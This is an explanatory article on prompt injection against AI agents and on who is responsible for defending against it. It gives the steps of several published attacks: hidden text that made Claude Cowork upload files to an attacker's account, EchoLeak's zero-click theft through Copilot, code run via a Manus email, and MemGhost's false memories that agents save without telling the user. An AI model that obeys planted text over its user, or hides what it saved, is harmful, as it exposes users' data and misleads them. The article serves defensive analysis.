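# Prompt injection against AI agents and who should be responsible for defence

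## How text in a file or web page can take control of an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts text that reads like an instruction where the model will process it, and the model acts on that text instead of, or as well as, the user's request. If the model can only answer questions, the damage is usually limited to a wrong or embarrassing reply. The damage can be much greater with an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, such as a file browser, a web browser or an email account, that chooses and carries out actions in several steps towards a goal the user has set. An attacker who can steer those steps can, for a while, do some of what the user can do, such as open or delete the user's files and send email from the user's address.

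Security researchers have known about prompt injection since September 2022, but nobody has found a complete fix, so it matters who is responsible for defending against it. Every agent involves several parties, and each can do something different about the attack. The person who suffers the loss is often the one who can do the least to prevent it.

### The agent's loop

In a hypothetical case, an accounts clerk at a small manufacturer has an agent that can read a shared folder and send email. The clerk asks it to summarise this month's supplier invoices and list what is due and when.

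The language model only takes in text and produces a continuation. Ordinary software does the rest. It first combines the product's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the clerk's request into one input. The model then outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that requests an action, in this case listing the files in the folder. The software carries out the request, appends the list to the input and runs the model again on the whole of it. Next, the model outputs a tool call to open the first invoice. The software opens it, appends its text and runs the model again. This continues until the model outputs a summary for the clerk instead of another tool call.

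*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a group mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, represents one step of such a loop as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is the action, *I* is the input it takes and *O* is the output that comes back. When the agent opens the seventh invoice, *a* is "read file", *I* is the location of the file and *O* is the text of the invoice. An attack can enter through *O*. The clerk and the product's designers wrote everything the model had at the start, but an outsider wrote the text of this invoice, and the model's choice of the next *a* depends on it.

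Suppose the seventh invoice comes from a fraudster posing as a supplier. A sentence in small, pale grey type below the bank details asks whoever processes the document to email the other files in the folder to an outside address. When the software extracts the text, it drops the colour and type size, so the sentence looks like any other in the model's input. If the model treats it as an instruction, its next output is a request to send an email with the files attached. The software sends the email because the clerk's employer gave the agent an email account. The loop then moves on to invoice eight, and the clerk receives a tidy summary. The attacker needed no password or malicious program, because the agent had permission for every step it took.

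### Why the model can obey the invoice

The clerk can easily tell the request from the invoice, because the clerk typed the request and somebody else wrote the invoice. A model receives both through the same channel. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's whole input as one continuous stream of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model processes text. That stream contains the system prompt, the clerk's request, the model's own earlier output and the seventh invoice, joined end to end.

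Developers do mark the parts with role tags, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The software inserts these tags, and an outsider normally cannot, because a typed imitation reaches the model as ordinary characters. Developers then train the model to follow text under a user tag and to treat text under a tool tag as information only. But the tags are just more tokens in the stream, and in a basic agent, no component outside the model checks whether the clerk's words or the fraudster's led to the next action. The model has to infer the source of the text from cues it learned to use in training, which include the tag but also the phrasing, which the attacker chooses.

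Ye and colleagues wanted to know which kind of evidence has more influence on the model. They took neutral passages from web crawls, wrapped each one in each of five role tags, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output, at every token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from these activations which tag surrounds a token. Since the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the tags. For a token *t* with activations *h*<sub>t</sub>, they call the probability P(user | *h*<sub>t</sub>) Userness. It measures how strongly the model represents that token as the user's words. Toolness is the same measure for tool output.

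The researchers applied the probes to 200 real conversations across four models, with user-written text placed under a tool tag. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent and Toolness never exceeded 20 per cent, whereas Userness should have dropped to about zero if the tag governed the model's representation. A smaller test on a conversation about gardening produced a similar result for another role. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent with the entire conversation under a user tag.

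Those results concern what happens inside the model, so Ye and colleagues also tested what an agent does under attack. They gave it a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload the file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 versions, some of which explicitly claimed that the user was speaking. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with the command's Userness score, from 2 per cent in the lowest-scoring group to 70 per cent in the highest. The score was available before the model had produced any output. Wording that raises the score might also make the command more compelling in some other way. They report that the score still predicted success when they controlled for which speaker the wording claimed, which makes that explanation less likely, though I don't think it rules it out.

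In another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the cause, the researchers planted text that imitated the model's private reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. Deliberately absurd arguments succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60 and 63 per cent of the time), so persuasion can hardly explain the effect. When a second model rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

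The probes cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In a plain-language companion to the paper, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that most leading commercial models now resist the forged reasoning, but they suspect that these models are no better at tracking where text comes from. A model can ignore the sentence in the invoice because it identifies the sentence as coming from a tool, or because requests to mail files to strangers resemble attacks in its training. Tracking the source would protect against any wording, while recognising familiar attacks protects only against similar wordings. A model that treats every request to send files as suspect will also resist the clerk's own requests.

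### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the request and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase, even after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was worried because programmers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he admitted that he knew how to stop the other common attacks on web software but had no idea how to stop this one reliably.

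These were direct injections, in which the attacker types directly into the system. That same week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work, and strangers soon got it to post threats to overthrow the president.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system and the user is the victim. They showed it on Bing's chat assistant, which could summarise the page open in the user's browser. Text on that page could steer the assistant even when the user could not see the text. An attacker could also plant the text on a site and wait for a search to bring it up, send it by email, or get users to copy and paste it themselves. The researchers noted that attackers might not have to script the steps, because a model given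 only a goal may work them out itself. They also foresaw assistants that would read instructions in an email, look up personal data and send it off, much like the clerk's situation.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to this confusion. He calls an attack prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text, a test that a later blog post, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks that imitate a role with more authority as injections. The difference matters a good deal for responsibility, because a jailbreaker is normally the user and wants the forbidden output, while the clerk does not. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds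 that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection, since they see a misbehaving model as an embarrassment for whoever trained it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where a name should go can make the database run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

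In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, a model with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post that said such a fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

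In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm because it leads experienced web developers to expect a clean fix. A database treats commands and stored values differently by design, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to rank instructions above data, or mark the data for it, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

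David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fix this one. He concludes that designers should assume attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating the model, and should limit the harm that results. If an agent can call a tool, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

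His argument is about current models, and he presents it as likely rather than certain. Ye and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, treating a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem. But a separation that a model learns in training would still need testing against new attacks, whereas a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands by design. The history of SQL injection also gives little reason for optimism. According to David C, the attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare. Those defaults came from software developers, not from website visitors.

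### Three conditions for data theft

If designers cannot rely on the model, they can still look at what a deceived model would need to do damage. Willison lists three requirements for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltrate it). In the clerk's case, the private data are the other files in the folder, the untrusted content is the fraudster's invoice, and the way to send data out is the email tool.

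Taking away any one of them stops the theft. The employer could run the agent on one invoice at a time, in a fresh session with access to nothing else. The grey sentence may still deceive the model, but the model could send only the fraudster's own invoice. The employer could instead stop the agent from processing anything from outsiders. That would block the invoices along with the sentence, so the clerk would lose the whole service, but it suits an agent that works only on the company's own documents. Or the employer could remove the email tool and every other outside connection. The deceived model would still request an email, but no software could send it, and the clerk would still get the summary.

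"Every other connection" is the hard part because, as Willison points out, loading an image from a web address can carry data to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Even so, he thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove without ruining the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests that could carry data away. OpenAI states that the mode does not keep injected text out of what ChatGPT processes, and that such text can still make an answer wrong. In the clerk's case, an injected sentence that gets the agent to list the wrong bank account in its summary could cost the company a payment even if no files are sent out.

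Deletion does not need all three conditions either. If the clerk's agent can delete files, a sentence in an invoice can make it empty the folder, even if the agent has no private data and no way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) partly allows for this. It permits an agent at most two of three properties in one session unless a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it. The properties follow Willison's list, except that Meta widens the last one from sending data out to changing anything at all. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, but Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with both can do harm even without private data. The invoice example shows that he is right, and that his three conditions are a poor test for sabotage, though a good one for theft.

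### Four roles and three places for a defence

Four parties build, deploy or use the clerk's agent. The model developer trains the language model. The product maker builds the agent around it, chooses its tools and decides which actions the user must approve with a click. The deployer, here the clerk's employer, connects the product to the folder and the mailbox. The user is the clerk. One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also sells agents that run on them. Users can also end up in the product maker's role. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into agents, lets them combine tools from different suppliers, and the combination may meet all three of Willison's conditions even though no single supplier designed it to. Willison thinks that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools this way, and that those users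 have to avoid meeting all three conditions themselves.

A defence can be built into the model or the surrounding system, or left to the user. The developer is responsible for the model and can train it to be less likely to follow injected text. The product maker and the deployer are responsible for the system. They can add an input filter, a separate detector that looks for injected instructions before text reaches the model. They can also limit what the agent may read, do and send, regardless of what the model outputs. Xiang and colleagues write such a limit as a policy π, where the software carries out step *e* only if π(*e*) = 1. For the clerk's agent, π could be 0 for any email to an address outside the company. The software would then block the email to the fraudster even if the model had followed the grey sentence. More elaborate designs, such as Google's CaMeL, separate instructions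 from data so that text in an invoice cannot change the agent's plan.

A strict policy can also block legitimate requests, however. A genuine supplier's invoice may ask for confirmation of payment to be sent to a certain address, and the clerk may well want the agent to send it, even though the request comes from an outsider and appears in untrusted content. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a theoretically perfect model could not settle such ambiguous cases without a human, so they reserve a role for the user's judgement. They have in mind a person answering a specific question at a point the designers have chosen. This is much easier for the clerk than spotting one grey sentence in the seventh of forty invoices, or an unexpected email among the agent's many actions.

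## Claude Cowork: users were told to watch for attacks, and files could still be taken

Anthropic asked customers for that kind of vigilance when it released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. The user chooses a folder on their computer and describes a task, and the agent can read, edit and create files in that folder. It could, for example, make a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots or tidy a messy downloads folder, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Anthropic labelled the first version a "research preview" and offered it only on Macs, to subscribers who paid at least $100 a month.

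### What Anthropic told users

Anthropic warned of prompt injection in the launch announcement. It said that it had built defences, but that securing what agents do was still an active area of development in the industry. On its help page, it advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to files with sensitive information, such as financial documents. It also advised them to limit Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the web browser, to trusted sites, and to add only sites they trusted if they widened Claude's default internet access. Finally, it advised them to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

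On the same day, Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, objected that it was unfair to ask people who are not programmers to watch for attacks. He liked the product and thought the warning was honest, because no company can promise that its filters will stop every attack. His own trial run gives an idea of what monitoring would involve. He asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. The agent began with a Unix file-search command, found 46 drafts, and then ran 44 web searches to check which of them he had already published. Willison could read the command, and he guessed from a file path in it that Cowork was running in a sandbox, but an accounts clerk would probably not have understood it.

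### How the files left

Two days later the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration of file theft. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates, and uploads a document of the sort people share on online forums. The document poses as a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches Claude how to do a particular kind of task, and the user asks Cowork to apply it to the folder. It contains an injection in text too small and pale for a person to see. Claude reads the injection, picks out the largest file and uploads it to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asks the user to approve anything. The attacker can then open a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

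A skill suits an attacker because the user wants Claude to follow what it contains, but PromptArmor's researchers say an ordinary document or web page would also work. They ran the demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a user uploaded a malicious software integration guide, and customer records were stolen by the same route from the larger Opus 4.5, which has a better record of resisting injections. PromptArmor reported no success rates for either model, so its results show that the theft was possible but not how often it would have succeeded.

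### A permitted address and an unknown recipient

Cowork ran Claude's commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. This machine could connect only to addresses on an allowlist. If the hidden text had told Claude to send the loan estimate to the attacker's server, the software would have blocked the request. But the list had to include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

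All of Anthropic's API customers use that same address. Each request includes the customer's API key, a secret string that Anthropic's server uses to identify the account. Customers can also store files in their accounts. In PromptArmor's attack, the hidden text supplied the attacker's key, so when Claude sent the file to the approved address, the server stored it in the attacker's account, as it would for any customer. Restricting Claude to approved addresses did not control whose account received the file.

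The gap is easy to see in the notation of Xiang and colleagues, in which π(*e*) = 1 permits a step *e*. The input to a network request includes an address *d* and a key *k*. If *L* is the list of permitted addresses, Cowork's rule was

π(*e*) = 1 if *d* ∈ *L*, and 0 otherwise.

The rule does not include the key *k*. To stop the theft, it must also require *k* = *k*<sub>session</sub> for requests to Anthropic's API, where *k*<sub>session</sub> is the credential Anthropic issued for this user's session. Blocking file uploads would not have been enough, because an attacker could also try to send the data as chat messages to their own account.

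Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, gives a frank account of the mistake. The engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now think of each entry as a "capability grant" that lets the agent use every function it can reach through that address. By allowing their own API, they had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The post does not name the outside party who reported the problem, but Willison (2026) recognised it as the attack he had written about in January.

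### The earlier report

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, found this route before Cowork existed and describes it in *Claude Pirate*. In 2025 Anthropic began to let the code that Claude runs in its web app make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited these requests to a short list of addresses, mostly software download sites for programmers. Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API.

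In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document. Hidden instructions in the document lead Claude to look up the user's last conversation, save it as a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a key in plain view looked suspicious, until Rehberger made the request look more ordinary. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

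Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform on which companies receive such reports. An hour later he got a reply saying it was out of scope because it was a model safety issue. That label affects who has to act. If the fault lies in the model's behaviour, the remedy is more training, and users should be careful in the meantime. Rehberger thought the fault lay in the default network setting, which an engineer could change. He also distinguished safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries, such as an attacker who plants text in a document.

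Anthropic came round to his view of the classification within five days. On 30 October it confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that closing the report had been an error in its process. That did not close the route. Anthropic's documentation already mentioned the general risk, and it recommended that users watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Techzine reported the same position from the company that autumn. When PromptArmor published in January, it described the flaw as one that Anthropic had acknowledged but not remedied. (Some press coverage, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), traced it to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Rehberger's own account concerns the web app.)

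Public demonstration of the attack seems to have sped up the repair. On 16 January, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and change how it interacted with the API. The May engineering post describes a finished repair but gives no date for it, so Anthropic closed the route in Cowork at some point between mid-January and that post. The web app, where Rehberger had first found the weakness, was still exposed when another security firm, Oasis Security, examined it. Its report *Claudy Day*, published in March 2026, describes a chain of three flaws there, one of which again let a deceived Claude upload data to an attacker's account. By then, nearly five months after Rehberger's report, Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw and was working on the other two.

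### Whether the advice would have helped

Following Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive files away from Cowork would have limited the loss, since Claude cannot upload what it cannot read. But the advice conflicts with the reasons for using the product. Someone who wants a spreadsheet of expenses has to give Cowork financial documents, and someone with a messy downloads folder may not know what is in it. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic gave this advice while encouraging people to organise their desktops with Cowork. The accounts clerk, whose invoices are all financial documents, could follow the advice fully only by giving up the agent.

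By 10 February the help page also gave the more practical advice to create a separate working folder for Claude and keep backups. A clerk who copied only this month's invoices into such a folder would have kept the payroll out of reach. A separate folder would not have protected the loan estimate in PromptArmor's example, because the user wanted Cowork to analyse that file.

The advice about the browser did not apply to the demonstration, because the injection arrived in an uploaded file. It could have prevented a variant in which Claude read the hidden text on a web page. But users cannot vouch for everyone who writes on a site they trust, and a reputable forum may well carry a stranger's document. Keeping to trusted sites would hardly affect somebody sorting files, but somebody comparing suppliers online would lose most of the web.

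An office worker can easily avoid granting extra internet access, but that would not have stopped the attack, because it used Anthropic's API, which is on the default list of allowed addresses. Even if Cowork had asked whether to trust this address, a sensible user would have agreed, having already trusted Anthropic with the files.

The remaining defence was for the user to monitor Cowork. It displayed the upload as a command that the user could click on to see in full. The command sent a file from the folder the user had asked about to Anthropic's own address. The only sign of theft was the key, which the user would have had to recognise as somebody else's. A programmer might have wondered why an analysis required an upload. But one command was enough to send the file, so even a programmer who was reading along might have understood too late.

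In the February version of its help page, Anthropic told users not to expect to check every command, but to look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they had not mentioned, or going beyond the task. In PromptArmor's attack, Claude took a file that was part of the job and contacted no unfamiliar website. It did go beyond the task, but users could only have known that by opening the command and understanding it. Checking commands this closely also removes much of the benefit of an agent that Anthropic sold as able to work on its own.

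The burden is also heavier for less technical users. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that people with strong technical skills know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connections, but that most of Cowork's intended users do not. PromptArmor said it published partly in the hope that users would get better at identifying suspicious actions. Its demonstration gives little support to that hope, because the researchers describe the hidden text as practically impossible to detect and the upload needed no approval.

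### Who could have closed the route

Employers had somewhat more power than their staff. They can refuse to install Cowork, and Anthropic lets administrators of business accounts restrict which folders it may open. But an administrator could not remove Anthropic's API from the allowlist without disabling Cowork. Employers also had trouble watching for the theft, because the virtual machine that confined Claude also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Anthropic's engineers offered them event logs to inspect afterwards. Some deployers have mainly passed the advice along. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells members of the university to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder that Claude can access.

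As model developer, Anthropic could make Claude more resistant, and the trouble Rehberger had attacking it shows that its training had some effect. Anthropic's engineers are too pessimistic when they write that the model-level defences had nothing anomalous to catch in the allowlist attack. A document with invisible text and a stranger's API key is anomalous, and Claude had refused Rehberger's versions for similar reasons. Rehberger still got through eventually, and so did PromptArmor, with two different models.

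Anthropic could stop the upload even when hidden text had completely deceived the model. Its engineers added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API and forwards only those with the session's own credential, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. They put the check there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Only Anthropic could add this check, because it built the virtual machine.

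Rehberger had suggested much the same fix in October, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic therefore had a report of the weakness and a proposed fix eleven weeks before it released Cowork. The fix did not depend on solving prompt injection, and users would not miss what it blocked, since an office worker has no reason to send files to a stranger's Anthropic account.

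An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 supports the same kind of control. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because this was a direct injection, Claude had good reason to treat the text as the user's own request. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them, would still have prevented the theft. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the same conclusion and warns against relying on approvals or on filters that try to infer intent.

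The proxy closes one route, but a product maker has to keep looking for others. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a way to get private data out of Claude's ordinary chat through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had restricted that tool to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, a design Willison had admired.

### Anthropic's side of the case

The sandbox did prevent a good deal of harm. PromptArmor's attacker could take files from the folder the user had connected but not from the rest of the disk, and Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. Willison admitted that he often ran Claude Code with its permission checks off and without any such protection. Anthropic had provided a sandbox for people who had never heard of one, and it later published details of how the sandbox failed.

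Anthropic's warnings were candid too, and by labelling Cowork a research preview it told early customers that the product was unfinished. Customers who accept a preview accept that it may have faults nobody has found yet, but Anthropic had known about this one since October, which makes the label a weaker excuse. Anthropic also couldn't argue that a specific warning would have helped attackers, because Rehberger had already described the method in public. It also expanded access quickly, opening Cowork to $20-a-month subscribers on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor's demonstration, and offering the preview on all its paid plans, including those for companies, by 10 February.

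Anthropic's engineers have since taken a position close to Willison's objection. In their May post, they write that nobody should expect an office worker without technical training to judge terminal commands, and that such a user needs a boundary that is always on. A table in the post marks reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork. The help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, has changed less. The version that followed product changes on 6 October 2026 still advises users, in the same words, to monitor Claude for suspicious actions. It no longer has the preview label, and it explains prompt injection with an example. It also lists more safeguards than in February, including a requirement that the user approve any permanent deletion of files. Anthropic has made automated review of actions the default in Cowork's browser side panel. Cowork's tasks now run in an isolated environment on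 Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic cautions that this isolation does not limit what Claude can read or do through the access a user has granted.

The page also still says, as it did in February, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". The list of what this covers has grown to include scheduled tasks, which Cowork can run while the user's computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that users cannot monitor these tasks in real time, and advises them to keep sensitive files out of them and review the results after each run. Users might notice a botched summary this way, but they are unlikely to notice a theft. Anthropic's own engineers point out that the log shows only a successful, authorised request after an injection has led an agent to send data away.

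## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Manus: attacks that left the user nothing to catch in time

Cowork displayed its upload as a command, so an expert who opened it at the right moment had a slim chance of spotting the theft. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Manus, two other products that can read their users' email, had no such chance. Copilot could leak a company's internal data while answering an unrelated question. Manus warned its user about a malicious email only after code from the email had run.

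### EchoLeak: theft without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds the best matches to the model's input. Only employees can question Copilot, but an outsider can get text into that input by emailing an employee.

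In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything, or even open the email. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something else and Copilot's search retrieves it. To make a match likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many everyday topics, such as staff onboarding and leave.

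The first of Microsoft's several protections was an input filter. The researchers got past it by phrasing the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Ravia considers such emails hard to detect because the instructions could plausibly be meant for a person and there are few good collections of real attacks to train a filter on.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the data had to leave through its answer. The injected text instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and write it into a web address, so that opening the address would send the information to whoever controlled it. Copilot's second protection removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual link notation, and a less common one got through. The theft still needed a click, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which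 a browser loads automatically.

The researchers then faced a third protection, an allowlist for images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. The researchers first tried SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but that route worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a Teams service that would fetch any address it received, without the user's consent. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the data went with the request. Cowork's allowlist had the same kind of gap, since an approved address led to an unapproved recipient.

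Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have given the employee a clue. In the email, the attacker asked the recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The researchers had removed the user's part in the attack step by step. Users could have stopped the first version by not clicking on strange links, and the SharePoint version by not accepting strange invitations. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented the last version. Aim Security has an interest in saying this because it sells protection against such attacks, but the attack chain supports the claim. An employee who happened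 to open the email might have found it odd and deleted it, but it contained only text, and nothing in it suggested that Copilot would act on it.

### Microsoft's repair, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. On 11 June, Aim Labs published its account and Microsoft issued an advisory under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action required from users, and as not exploited.

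Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. We have largely Microsoft's word for this, though Microsoft was well placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It exploited a real weakness in a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

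Customers were therefore exposed for about four months to a flaw they had not heard of. Companies normally keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, because publicity would help attackers, but this also means that only the company can act.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from a company's internal documents in the model's input. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, though it then misses some relevant information. They also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey instructions inside them. This is a weaker defence, because role tags had little influence on the models that Ye and colleagues examined.

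### Manus: the message that came too late

Manus is a general-purpose agent that runs code on a server and can connect to accounts such as Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by security researchers at Salt Labs. They first sent an email with plainly worded hidden instructions to an inbox that Manus could read. Manus identified the email as malicious and told the inbox's owner.

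Salt Labs was not reassured. Its researchers thought Manus had already begun to follow the email, and that a security mechanism interrupted it only because the action looked dangerous. The owner's safety therefore depended on the mechanism detecting the danger in time. The researchers tried several ways of disguising the instructions and eventually found an unusual encoding that worked. Manus appears to have started decoding the text to display it, and the decoding ran the code hidden in it. Manus notified the owner after the code had run.

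The code was a simple test statement, so it showed that a stranger's email could run code on the agent's server, but not how much damage such code could do. An earlier demonstration gives some idea of how useful access to that server might be to an attacker. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Rehberger used injected text to make Manus open its internal code editor to the internet and send the address and password to an attacker. The tool that opened the connection did not require human confirmation.

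Salt Labs reported the email flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, and has since said that the flaw is fixed. TechRadar mentions no victims. It expects that attackers could find other disguises, which seems likely, since the researchers had tried several before one worked. Salt Labs concludes that companies need checks on prompts and model behaviour but must also control what an agent does with its tools.

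### What a warning and a notice can each achieve

In both of Salt Labs' tests, the owner learned that an email was malicious, but the two notices had very different uses. A warning before an action can prevent the harm if the agent waits for an answer or has already stopped, as it had in the first Manus test. If the agent carries on while the user reads the warning, it will usually finish before the user can stop it.

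A notice after the action can limit further harm, but it cannot bring back a stolen file, because the attacker already has a copy. The owner can disconnect the agent from Gmail and change any password it might have read. If the code deleted files, the owner may be able to restore them from a backup. A bank can sometimes stop a payment if it is told quickly enough, and an employer can tell the people whose data leaked. The owner can also report the attack to the product maker, which can then block the same attack on other users.

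To do most of this, the owner needs to know that code ran, what it had access to and whether any data left. A late notice that only calls an email suspicious could do harm, because the owner may assume that the agent caught the attack and do nothing. EchoLeak's victims would not have received even that notice, so they could not have limited the damage or reported it.

### False memories and delayed harm

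A notice after an injection can still prevent harm that comes later, and such delays are possible when an agent has a memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four demonstrations against agents in about ten days of July 2026, including one on poisoned memory. Another, by Manifold Security, concerned Claude for Chrome, an extension that runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. It did not check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's Gmail. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

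MemGhost, a memory attack that researchers published on 6 July, needs only one email. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes how it works against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps notes about its user in text files and loads the main ones at the start of every session. When OpenClaw checks the inbox and reads the attacker's email, it saves a false note and doesn't mention this in its reply. It then loads the false note with the others in a later session. One false note in the tests raised the user's supposed daily sending limit on Zelle, an American payment service, to $10,000. A user who asked about a large transfer a week later could get a wrong answer and have no reason to connect it with an old email.

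The researchers trained a model to write these emails by practising on a copy of a personal agent, rewarding the model when the agent saved the note without telling the user. They then tested it on 56 new cases, counting an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, hid it and gave an altered answer in a later session. With the agent working in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools on Sonnet 4.6. The agents had some resistance, since crude orders to save something and say nothing mostly failed.

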